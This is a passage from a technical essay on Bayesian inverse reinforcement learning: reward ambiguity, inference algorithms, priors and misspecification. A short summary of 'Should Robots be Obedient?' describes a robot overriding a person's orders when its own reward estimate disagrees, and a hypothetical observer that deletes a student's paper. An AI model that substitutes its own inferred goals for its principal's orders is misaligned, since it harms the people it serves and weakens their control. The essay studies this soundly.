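3. Some of these pairs contain rewards that nobody would accept as what the person wants.
4. Those pairs are about as short as the shortest pair that produces π.
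5. The pair that people would accept is considerably longer.

If all five hold, a simplicity prior directs the observer to a wrong reward.

The corridor illustrates step 3. Suppose the driver always presses "right". Each row of the table contains an explanation that fits her behaviour perfectly, and the last column shows how an apprentice behaves when it maximises the inferred reward in the original corridor.

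| How the driver decides | Her reward | What the apprentice does |
|---|---|---|
| plans as well as possible | 1 in cell 3 | drives to cell 3 |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing "right" | presses "right" |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for pressing "right" | presses "left" |
| plans as badly as possible | −1 in cell 3 | stays away from cell 3 |
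| presses "right" whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | presses anything |

The apprentices in the third and fourth rows have a policy loss of 2.5, the largest possible here. When the planner is known, the ambiguity left by unlimited demonstrations is usually harmless until the environment changes, but when the planner is unknown, it can cause the maximum loss even in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Watching the driver elsewhere does not help, because π already covers every situation.

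### The proof, and what it rules out

The proof of step 4 is short. Take the simplest pair $(p,R)$ that produces π, and write a program that does the following:

1. Construct $p$ and $R$.
2. Apply $p$ to $R$, which gives π.
3. Return a planner that always outputs π, together with a reward of zero.

The second and third instructions have a fixed length, however complicated the person is. Call it $c$. Writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that always outputs π, we have

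$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c.$$

Changing the third instruction gives the same bound for the second and third rows of the table. The fourth row needs a separate argument. For any pair $(p,R)$, let the opposite planner $-p$ be defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. A short program converts $(p,R)$ to $(-p,-R)$, and another converts it back, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$.

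Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore proved that these degenerate explanations of π are at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest one. This does not establish that the degenerate explanations are more probable, because under the prior $2^{-K}$ a difference of 30 bits, which is less than four characters of code, changes the probability by a factor of a billion. If the acceptable pair happened to be the simplest, a degenerate pair built from it could have a far lower prior probability. The claim that the posterior favours degenerate explanations depends on step 5, which the paper presents as a conjecture.

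The result for opposite rewards is harder to avoid. Two extra minus signs add at most a few bits, and which of the two pairs needs them depends on the language. Control engineers usually write cost functions for a controller to minimise, while economists write utilities to maximise. If a program contains a table of numbers and searches for the lowest, we cannot tell from the program whether the numbers measure what the person wants or what she is trying to avoid.

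### Is the acceptable explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for step 5. Human biases are intricate. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. Thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

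The intricacy of biases does not establish the point alone, because any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must also reproduce the effects of anchoring. The point depends on whether the acceptable pair contains information beyond the policy, and the second reason suggests that it does. Given an acceptable pair, a short program could calculate both the policy and the size of the person's error in every situation, so the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. If a short rule could calculate the errors from the policy, including them would add almost nothing to that length. The long, unsuccessful search for such a rule is evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

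The shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself consist of a planner and a reward, because that is how the behaviour arises. The acceptable pair would then add no complexity. Whether human minds are organised this way is an open empirical question. I suspect they are not, at least not so neatly that the shortest program would divide exactly where people separate wishes from mistakes.

A related objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also count against simplicity in physics, which physicists use successfully. Empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, and this explanation would be little longer than the best real one. For prediction alone, it doesn't matter which of two theories we choose if their predictions are the same. But an apprentice needs the reward itself, and two pairs that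 predict the same behaviour can imply opposite actions for it. The objection is therefore stronger against step 5, where the supporting arguments for physics and psychology look alike, than against the worry about opposite rewards.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one in which the single character "0" stands for the acceptable pair. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which the steps of the proof are short. Someone could choose a language with built-in terms for human wishes and errors, but they would still be making the missing assumption through their choice of language.

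Penalising slow programs does not help either, because the planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy. To keep the other degenerate pairs fast, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's code, find the policy inside it, and run that policy directly.

Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the planner-reward pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the pairs whose planners use only immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all of these pairs. Others would remain, such as one in which a driver ignores the reward in half the states and is rewarded for exactly what she does in the rest.

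Fixing the planner works better. Knowing that the driver plans rationally rules out the pairs that ignore or reverse the reward. A reward for exactly the observed actions still fits, but now simplicity can count against it. In a large building, the shortest description of those actions may be "whatever a rational driver would do to reach room 12", which contains both the true reward and a planner. If the planner takes 100 characters of code (800 bits), the true reward is 800 bits shorter and has $2^{800}$ times the prior probability. The advantage vanishes if the language has a one-word command for planning, or if the behaviour is so uniform that "likes pressing 'right'" is as short as "wants cell 3". The working systems described above succeed in roughly this way, by assuming a good deal about the planner and using simplicity only to choose the reward.

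### Evidence from outside behaviour

If the driver says that she is trying to reach cell 3, her statement does not by itself rule out that she hates cell 3 and plans badly. Speaking is behaviour, so the policy already includes her words, and each degenerate pair reproduces them. To use her words as evidence of what she wants, the observer has to go beyond simplicity and add the reasonable assumption that people's statements about their wishes tend to be true.

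The theorem concerns an observer who knows only the policy, so another reply is to look inside the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this with a poker example. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the two rewards are exact opposites. Inspecting her decision procedure could show which reward she has, if it estimates her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other. But the observer would still have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards, the manner and the chance of winning. Variable names may reveal this in a computer program, but neurons have no such labels.

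### Assuming the biases, or learning them

If the observer knows how the demonstrator errs, her errors can even help the observer infer her reward function. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a demonstrator who is near a hole and has rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational demonstrator moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her choice gives no information about them. An optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her choice shows which reward is larger.

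Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah et al. (2019) imagine a graduate student who works late into the night on a paper and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student is biased toward immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

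They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Since the theorem shows that this assumption is not enough, they added one of two others. Either the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks and can learn her planner from those, or the demonstrator is close to optimal, in which case the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner and then adapts.

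The tests used random 14×14 gridworlds and 12 simulated demonstrators. Ten of the demonstrators had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six chose partly at random. Each method received 8,000 policies. In tests where it was also given some of the rewards, it received 7,000 and had to infer the other 1,000. The table shows how much of the available reward an apprentice earned by planning with the inferred reward. The last two columns are for one demonstrator, which gives in to a small reward on the way to a larger one.

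| Method | Reward earned, all 12 | Reward earned, tempted demonstrator | Her actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns both | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
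| Network, learns both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Exact planning, assumes an optimal planner | 71.9% | 96.1% | 24.9% |

The fifth row comes close to demonstrating the theorem experimentally. Without an assumption about the planner, the network predicted the demonstrator's actions better than any other method, yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless. It also scored 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators separately. This would happen if the network had learned to ignore the reward, leaving the inferred rewards at their random starting values, though the paper does not say whether it did. The method in the last row inferred a good reward but predicted actions poorly, partly because several actions are often equally good.

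Rohin Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the demonstrator's biases helped, but that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance by more than this learning improved it. Their results support this only for the six demonstrators without random errors, for whom exact planning did best even when it assumed the wrong planner. For a demonstrator with Boltzmann noise and no other bias, exact planning earned 8.7%, while learning both the biases and the reward from a near-optimal start earned 91.3%.

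Both successful methods depend on an assumption that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. The stronger of the two assumptions used here is that the rewards in some tasks are known. With real people, someone would have to provide the 7,000 known rewards, and inferring them from behaviour would already require an assumption about the planner.

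## What it costs to compute the posterior

Computing the posterior exactly is feasible only for the smallest MDPs. The denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(D)$, is an integral over every possible reward function, with one dimension for each state or feature. If each state's reward is limited to ten values, the three-cell corridor has 1,000 possible reward functions, and an MDP with 1,000 states has $10^{1000}$. The likelihood under each reward function depends on its optimal Q-values, so the observer has to solve a planning problem for every one.

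Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral $p(D)$. It takes a random walk through the space of rewards and accepts or rejects each step using the ratio of the posterior densities at the proposed and current rewards, in which $p(D)$ cancels. It still has to solve a planning problem for each proposed reward.

### The bill for 1,000 states

Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with guessed values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state and action until the values settle. Each sweep multiplies the error by $\gamma$, so reducing it a millionfold takes about 131 sweeps when $\gamma=0.9$. With 1,000 states and four actions, a sweep takes 4 million multiplications if any state can lead to any other. One reward function therefore takes about $5\times10^{8}$ multiplications, and 100,000 sampled reward functions take about $5\times10^{13}$, or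 15 hours at a billion multiplications per second. If each action can lead to only five states, as in a gridworld, the total time falls to about four minutes.

Planning in a small, known MDP is therefore practical. It takes too long when the state is an image or a patient's medical record, because the observer then has to train a neural network to estimate Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one training run can take hours and that a sampler would need thousands of them. At one hour-long run per sample, 100,000 samples would take about 11 years.

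### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves work by reusing the previous policy:

1. Start at a random point on a grid of reward functions with spacing δ, and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point $\tilde R$ at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of π under $\tilde R$. With the policy fixed, they are a linear function of the reward.
4. If some action now beats the one π prescribes, update the policy. A few rounds of improvement usually suffice, because the new optimal policy tends to resemble the old one.
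5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\;p(\tilde R\mid D)/p(R\mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay put.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the driver in the corridor has pressed "right" once in each cell, β is 4 and the prior is uniform. The sampler is at the goal reward (0, 0, 1) and proposes a move to (0, 0, 0.75). "Right" is still the best button in every cell, so the policy needs no update. The likelihood falls from 0.61 to 0.50, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.82.

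PolicyWalk can use any prior whose density the observer can calculate up to a constant. This includes the Ising prior, whose hard-to-compute normalizing constant $Z$ cancels along with $p(D)$.

However, the sampler moves slowly. With 1,000 states, 100,000 steps give each reward about 100 chances to change. If the grid spacing is 0.1 and the sampler accepts every move, a reward typically ends up about 1 away from where it started, which is only half the range from −1 to 1. The 100,000 samples therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent samples.

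### A theorem about small rewards

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in $O(N^2\log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps, where $N$ is the number of states. The theorem requires a uniform prior on $[-R_{\max},R_{\max}]$, with $R_{\max}$ of order $1/N$.

The proof uses a result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on an $n$-dimensional cube that extends a distance $d$ either side of zero. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the density. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any coordinate, and that it never dips more than $b$ below a straight line between two of its points. Then the walk converges in

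$$O\big(n^2d^2L^2\,e^{2b}\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

steps. The factor $e^{2b}$ reflects the time that a walk can spend stuck on one peak before it crosses to another. For PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir obtain

$$b=\frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, then $N$ cancels and $b$ is a constant, though it can still be large. With $R_{\max}=1/N$, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, $b$ is 20 and $e^{2b}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$.

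Rescaling the rewards afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, does not make the bound on rewards harmless, because small rewards with β fixed flatten the likelihood. To keep the original inference problem, the observer must multiply β by $N$, which gives

$$b=\frac{2(\beta N)N(1/N)}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2\beta N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound on the number of steps is then exponential in the number of states. For 1,000 states and the numbers above, $e^{2b}$ is $e^{40{,}000}$.

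The published proof also omits the Boltzmann denominator as a constant, although it depends on the reward. The log-probability of one choice varies by at most $4\beta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole cube, so restoring the denominator at most doubles $b$, and the theorem still holds. The proof also assumes at most $N$ observed choices. With ten times as many, the exponent is ten times as large, so the guarantee weakens as the demonstrations become more informative.

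### Some posteriors are hard for every sampler

The following construction shows that some posteriors are hard to sample. An exponential upper bound alone doesn't show this, because a better proof might lower it. The construction encodes logic puzzles made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", which are solved by choosing which variables are true so that every clause holds. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

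Each variable has a weight with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. Each clause has an entrance where the demonstrator can either leave for a reward of 0 or enter a hall with three doors. For the clause above, the rooms behind the doors are worth $w_x$, $-w_y$ and $w_z$. She can choose the best door once inside, so entering beats leaving exactly when at least one room has a positive value. The observer sees her enter the hall at every entrance, many times, but never sees which door she takes.

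Any weights that make going in the better choice at every entrance give a solution to the puzzle, in which the variables with positive weights are true. If a solution exists, slightly more than two observations per variable at each entrance and a β that grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's size are enough to put nearly all the posterior probability on such weights. A sampler that was fast for every such MDP would therefore solve every puzzle quickly.

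This is a worst case, and small changes make the problem easy. If the observer also sees which door an optimal demonstrator chooses, the conditions on the weights become linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Inferring a goal from a short list is easy too. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, with three marked goals, an observer who assumes one fixed goal needs to solve only three planning problems. The number of possible goals grows quickly if goals can combine. With twenty places that a person may or may not want to visit, there are about a million.

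### Fewer planning problems

Michini and How wrote a separate paper in 2012 on making Bayesian IRL more efficient. They kept MCMC but concentrated the computation on parts of the state space close to the demonstrations, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Choi and Kim's MAP method follows the gradient of the posterior density uphill, so it needs far fewer candidates than a sampler. It also stores each policy it finds, along with that policy's reward optimality region. If a new candidate falls inside a stored region, the method reuses the policy instead of planning again. The prior must be differentiable and have a finite maximum, which excludes the Beta prior, whose density is infinite at both ends. The method returns one reward function, with no measure of uncertainty.

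Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, replace planning with data from other tasks. They assume that the observer has demonstrations from training tasks with known rewards, such as treatment goals that clinicians have written in patients' notes. The method estimates the likelihood of a candidate reward $R$ from what demonstrators did under similar rewards:

$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\frac{\sum_j K\big(d_j/h\big)\,K'\big(\lVert R-R_j\rVert/h'\big)}{\sum_j K'\big(\lVert R-R_j\rVert/h'\big)}.$$

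Here $d_j$ is the distance between $(s,a)$ and the $j$-th training example, $R_j$ is the reward behind that example, and the bell-shaped functions $K$ and $K'$ give nearer examples more weight. The formula contains no Q-values and works with any prior density. Mandyam and colleagues use uniform and Gaussian priors. They prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on the rewards that predict the demonstrator's behaviour if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards well enough.

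With few training tasks, the prior has much more influence than this theorem suggests. In one test, on a 2×2 gridworld, the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the true reward was (0, 0, 0, 1). With a Gaussian $K'$, a candidate $(r_1,r_2,r_3,r_4)$ changes the relative weight of the two training tasks only through the factor

$$\exp\!\big((r_1-r_2)/h'^2\big).$$

The rewards $r_3$ and $r_4$ cancel, so the likelihood does not depend on them. Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior more concentrated around the true reward than PolicyWalk's. But by their formula, the estimates for the last two states can't have come from the demonstrations. In general, $T$ training rewards give information about at most $T-1$ combinations of the reward parameters. In a 5×5 gridworld with 25 parameters and three training tasks, some of the estimates were wrong.

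In a simulation of sepsis treatment with three parameters and four training tasks, the method had lower policy loss than AVRIL, a faster method described below, when the test task supplied fewer than 1,000 demonstrated choices. AVRIL still had higher loss when given an "informative" prior from the training tasks. But that prior consisted of one mean and one variance, averaged over all the training rewards, so it contained no information about which states were good. The result is therefore weak evidence against informative priors.

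### Running the Bellman equation backwards

Calculating Q-values from rewards took 131 sweeps in the example above. Calculating rewards from Q-values takes only one:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values and uses this equation to calculate the corresponding rewards. It gets the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior density from the rewards. It can also calculate the gradient of the posterior with little computation, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient to make long moves with a good chance of acceptance.

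The table shows the seconds needed for each effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw. In the second row, PolicyWalk uses the same Hamiltonian moves.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, the better moves make sampling 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

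The change from rewards to Q-values requires a correction, because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The prior density for Q-values is

$$p_Q(Q)=p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma P_\pi),$$

where $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under the policy that is optimal for $Q$. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. It does make a difference to the prior. The table shows this for the corridor, with the independent state-only priors used earlier.

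| Where the optimal policy takes the cart | Determinant | Intended prior probability | Without the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| to one end, from every cell | 0.50 | 50% | 47% |
| back and forth between two cells | 0.75 | 33% | 21% |
| to either end, depending on the start | 0.25 | 17% | 32% |

Leaving out the determinant nearly doubles the prior probability of a driver who is content at either end. Demonstrations that reveal the optimal policy remove the discrepancy, because the determinant is the same for all rewards with that policy.

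For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values, and evaluates the prior at a chosen set of state-action pairs. The published algorithm for this case has no determinant, so the effective prior also depends on how the network's weights translate into rewards. On three simulated control tasks, ValueWalk matched the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. Training took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

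### AVRIL and its constraint weight

AVRIL, the method of Chan and van der Schaar, uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with a single optimisation. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, which define a distribution $q$. Another outputs a single estimate of each Q-value. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a sum over the demonstrated steps:

$$\sum\Big[\log P(a\mid s,Q)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

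The first term favors accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and the KL term keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The last term links the two networks by requiring the rewards implied by the Q-values to be probable under $q$. The constraint weight λ sets how strict this requirement is.

Chan and van der Schaar describe their prior as a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1. But they compute the KL term separately for each state-action pair, and at any single pair such a process is a standard normal distribution. The kernel therefore has no effect, and the prior the method actually uses treats all rewards as independent.

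The constraint weight can remove even more of the prior. Take a reward whose mean agrees exactly with the Q-values, and let its prior variance be $\sigma_0^2$. The terms in the objective that contain the variance $\sigma^2$ of $q$ are

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\ln\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

For λ below 1, the maximum is at $\sigma^2=(1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2$. For λ of 1 or more, the objective keeps improving as the variance shrinks to zero. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the result, though it is one of the main things that determine the variance in Bayesian inference.

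An experiment in the 2026 QVIRL paper shows the same sensitivity. Bajgar and colleagues modified AVRIL to use the environment's known dynamics and gave it five demonstrations in a 3×3 gridworld, with independent normal priors of standard deviation 66. With λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.2, the posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it was between 40 and 64 in ValueWalk's samples. At 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight states. The collapse may start well below λ = 1 because each state has one reward but five actions. If the last term counts every action and the KL term counts every state once, the threshold is 1/5.

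In Chan and van der Schaar's gridworld, the learned standard deviation is highest where the demonstrator seldom went, as it should be. However, their objective covers only demonstrated steps, so states without demonstrations never receive an update, and that alone could produce the pattern.

### QVIRL

QVIRL, the method that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in the same 2026 paper, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values instead of a single estimate. The reversed Bellman equation then gives a distribution over rewards. The only obstacle is the maximum over actions, since the largest of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it by a Gaussian with nearly the same mean and variance, using a method that Charles Clark published in 1961 and that takes the actions two at a time. Another approximation gives the average Boltzmann probability of each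 observed action. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log p(a\mid s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

This KL term compares joint distributions, so correlations in the prior affect it. It has a simple formula because both distributions are Gaussian, but this limits the prior to Gaussians and Gaussian processes. In a small MDP, Bayes' rule fixes the weight of the KL term. For continuous states, QVIRL averages the term over a batch of state-action pairs and multiplies it by an adjustable coefficient, so the user can make the prior stronger or weaker than Bayes' rule would.

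Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except for the Atari games, where it took up to seven hours on a graphics processor.

| Method | What it uses to avoid planning | Priors it can use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | the previous policy | any density known up to a constant | samples |
| Choi and Kim's MAP search | stored policies | densities with a slope and a finite peak | one reward function |
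| KD-BIRL | tasks with known rewards | any density, but few parameters | samples |
| ValueWalk | the reversed Bellman equation | any density with a slope | samples |
| AVRIL | one estimate of each Q-value | in effect, independent priors | a mean and variance for each reward |
| QVIRL | a joint distribution over Q-values | Gaussians and Gaussian processes | a joint Gaussian |

Most of the priors in earlier sections do not fit the fastest methods. The Laplace and Beta priors, the Ising prior with bounded rewards, and a mixture that reserves some probability for unusual people are non-Gaussian, so QVIRL would need a different way to calculate its KL term. A Gaussian may also approximate the posterior poorly. In ValueWalk's samples from a small gridworld, the goal had a negative reward only when other states did too, and some of the joint distributions had sharp edges.

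### Do the intervals contain the true reward?

If the prior and the likelihood are both correct, exact 90% posterior intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time on average. Bajgar and colleagues checked this on the 100 random 8×8 gridworlds described earlier, whose rewards were drawn from the prior. The last column gives the average distance that probability would have to move to turn each posterior into ValueWalk's.

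| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Average log density of the true reward | Distance from ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 1.70 |

The people who ran this comparison also developed QVIRL and ValueWalk. They gave AVRIL some help, though, by choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten separate gridworlds.

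Returning the prior and ignoring the demonstrations would also reach the 90% figure, because the rewards were drawn from the prior. QVIRL's closeness to ValueWalk is therefore better evidence of its accuracy than its coverage is. The prior is a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, so its average log density is −2.52. ValueWalk's −2.43 is only slightly better, which means that the demonstrations, at most 25 steps among 64 states, revealed little about most rewards. AVRIL did worse than the prior.

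AVRIL's predictions of behaviour were much less affected. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predicted action probabilities differed from ValueWalk's by 0.25, compared with 0.21 for QVIRL. A test based on predicted actions, such as Chan and van der Schaar's main experiment, could therefore easily miss the problem. In that experiment, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in intensive care more accurately than the other methods, but the medical records contain no true reward to compare with its inferred reward.

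An overconfident posterior also does harm when the apprentice chooses which demonstrations to request. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have the apprentice request each new demonstration from the starting point it expects to be most informative. The apprentice needs a new posterior after every demonstration, which multiplies the computation required. In the QVIRL paper's version of this setup, with up to 30 requests, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

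### Rewards for language models

When the demonstrator writes text, the state is the text so far and an action adds the next token, a word or part of a word. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on AVRIL for this setting. It criticizes AVRIL for changing the reward while the network is still learning Q-values for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward fixed.

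The prior matters a great deal for text. In the corridor, a reward that depended only on the state left one harmless constant undetermined. Text only grows, so two passages are linked, in the sense defined earlier, only if they differ in their last token. Demonstrations therefore leave one free number for every passage that someone could continue, even if the reward depends only on the state. A prior that gives a reward only to finished responses reduces these to one, but it assumes that nothing about an unfinished response matters in itself, which the demonstrations cannot confirm.

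A fair test of the prior in a method based on AVRIL would also have to control the constraint weight λ. If λ makes the posterior collapse, two priors could give the same results even if they would give different results under exact inference.

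## What happens when the prior is wrong

A prior can be wrong in three ways. It can give the true reward a probability of zero, so that no demonstration will raise it. It can give the true reward a low probability, which enough demonstrations will correct. Or it can be wrong only about things the demonstrations never reveal, such as whether the driver in the corridor wants cell 3 or dislikes the "left" button.

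### A thousand to one against the truth

Suppose an observer is choosing between two rewards and believes the false one is 1,000 times as probable as the true one. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions. Let $g$ be β times the difference between their Q-values under the true reward, and let the false reward be its exact opposite. She picks the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Each time she does, the log-odds move towards the truth by $g$, and each time she errs they move back by $g$. The average gain per choice is

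$$g\Big(\frac{2}{1+e^{-g}}-1\Big)=g\tanh\frac g2 .$$

If $g=1$, she chooses well 73% of the time, and each choice provides an average of 0.46 nats of evidence for the true hypothesis (a nat is the unit of evidence in natural logarithms). The prior odds against that hypothesis are $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats, so it takes about 15 choices, on average, to bring the odds to even. After 15 choices, there is a 62% chance that the true hypothesis is more probable than its rival.

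| β times the Q-value gap | Average evidence per choice, in nats | Choices needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 5 |
| any, if the rewards differ only by potential shaping | 0 | no number is enough |

In the last row, both rewards predict every choice equally well, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many choices are observed. An ordinary Gaussian prior can produce odds like these, because its density is 1,000 times lower at 3.7 standard deviations from the mean than at its peak.

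### When the true reward is missing

An observer whose prior excludes the truth can still become very confident. Suppose the driver likes cell 2, the middle of the corridor, but the observer thinks she wants either cell 3 or cell 1, with even odds. With β = 4, she presses towards the middle 79% of the time from either end, and in the middle she presses at random. If she presses equally often in each cell, the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average. But each press in the middle cell shifts the log-odds by 3 nats one way or the other, and these shifts accumulate like a random walk. After 100 presses in each cell, the odds have about a 70% chance of exceeding a million to one in favour of one of the wrong answers.

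*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot whose model of a person's reward has too few features or too many. At each step the person orders one of ten possible actions, and the robot either obeys or takes the action that looks best under its own estimate of her reward. Her reward is a weighted sum of ten features, and her orders follow a Boltzmann model. The paper measures how often the robot obeys and how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

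With missing features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. With superfluous features, it obeyed more often than with the correct ones and still converged to the best possible performance. This is partly because the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose it has ten randomly generated actions to choose from. If its model has only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature qualify, so it would refuse orders to take any of the other eight. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some weights.

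The robot in these simulations used the maximum-likelihood weights, so the experiment varied the set of possible rewards, not the prior over them. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as a prior that puts all its probability on a weight of zero for that feature. The paper also proves that a wrong β leaves this robot's actions unchanged but can change those of a robot that plans for the posterior mean, because β determines how much each choice counts relative to the prior. In the example above, an observer who assumes half the correct β counts each choice as half as much evidence, so they need 30 choices instead of 15 to overcome the same prior.

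### Detecting a bad fit

The observer of the driver who likes the middle could have noticed the problem by estimating β along with the reward. For both of his hypotheses, the best-fitting β is zero, so neither explains her behaviour better than random pressing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot arm with seven joints. The method fixes the length of the weight vector, so that β has a definite scale, and infers a joint distribution over weights and β. A low β for every set of weights suggests that none of them is right.

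In the first test, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were asked to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, the posterior spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

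The warning failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The method also had trouble with a feature that its model included. People lowered the cup towards the table gradually, whereas the optimal path went straight down and stayed there, so single demonstrations looked like noise. The method identified the right feature when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

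When a person corrects the arm while it is moving, Bobu and colleagues compare the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it, the push is an inefficient way of lowering the cup, so the estimated β is low and the robot learns little from the push. They tested this with another 12 people on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower error in the arm's path than keeping β fixed ($p=0.001$). The difference was not significant in the other two ($p=0.9991$). Participants also reported less unintended learning ($p=0.0046$).

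The robot still does not learn to hold the cup upright. When it ignores a correction, it falls back on its earlier estimate, and ultimately on the prior. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that, for any small amount of data, a rich set of rewards may contain a wrong one that fits.

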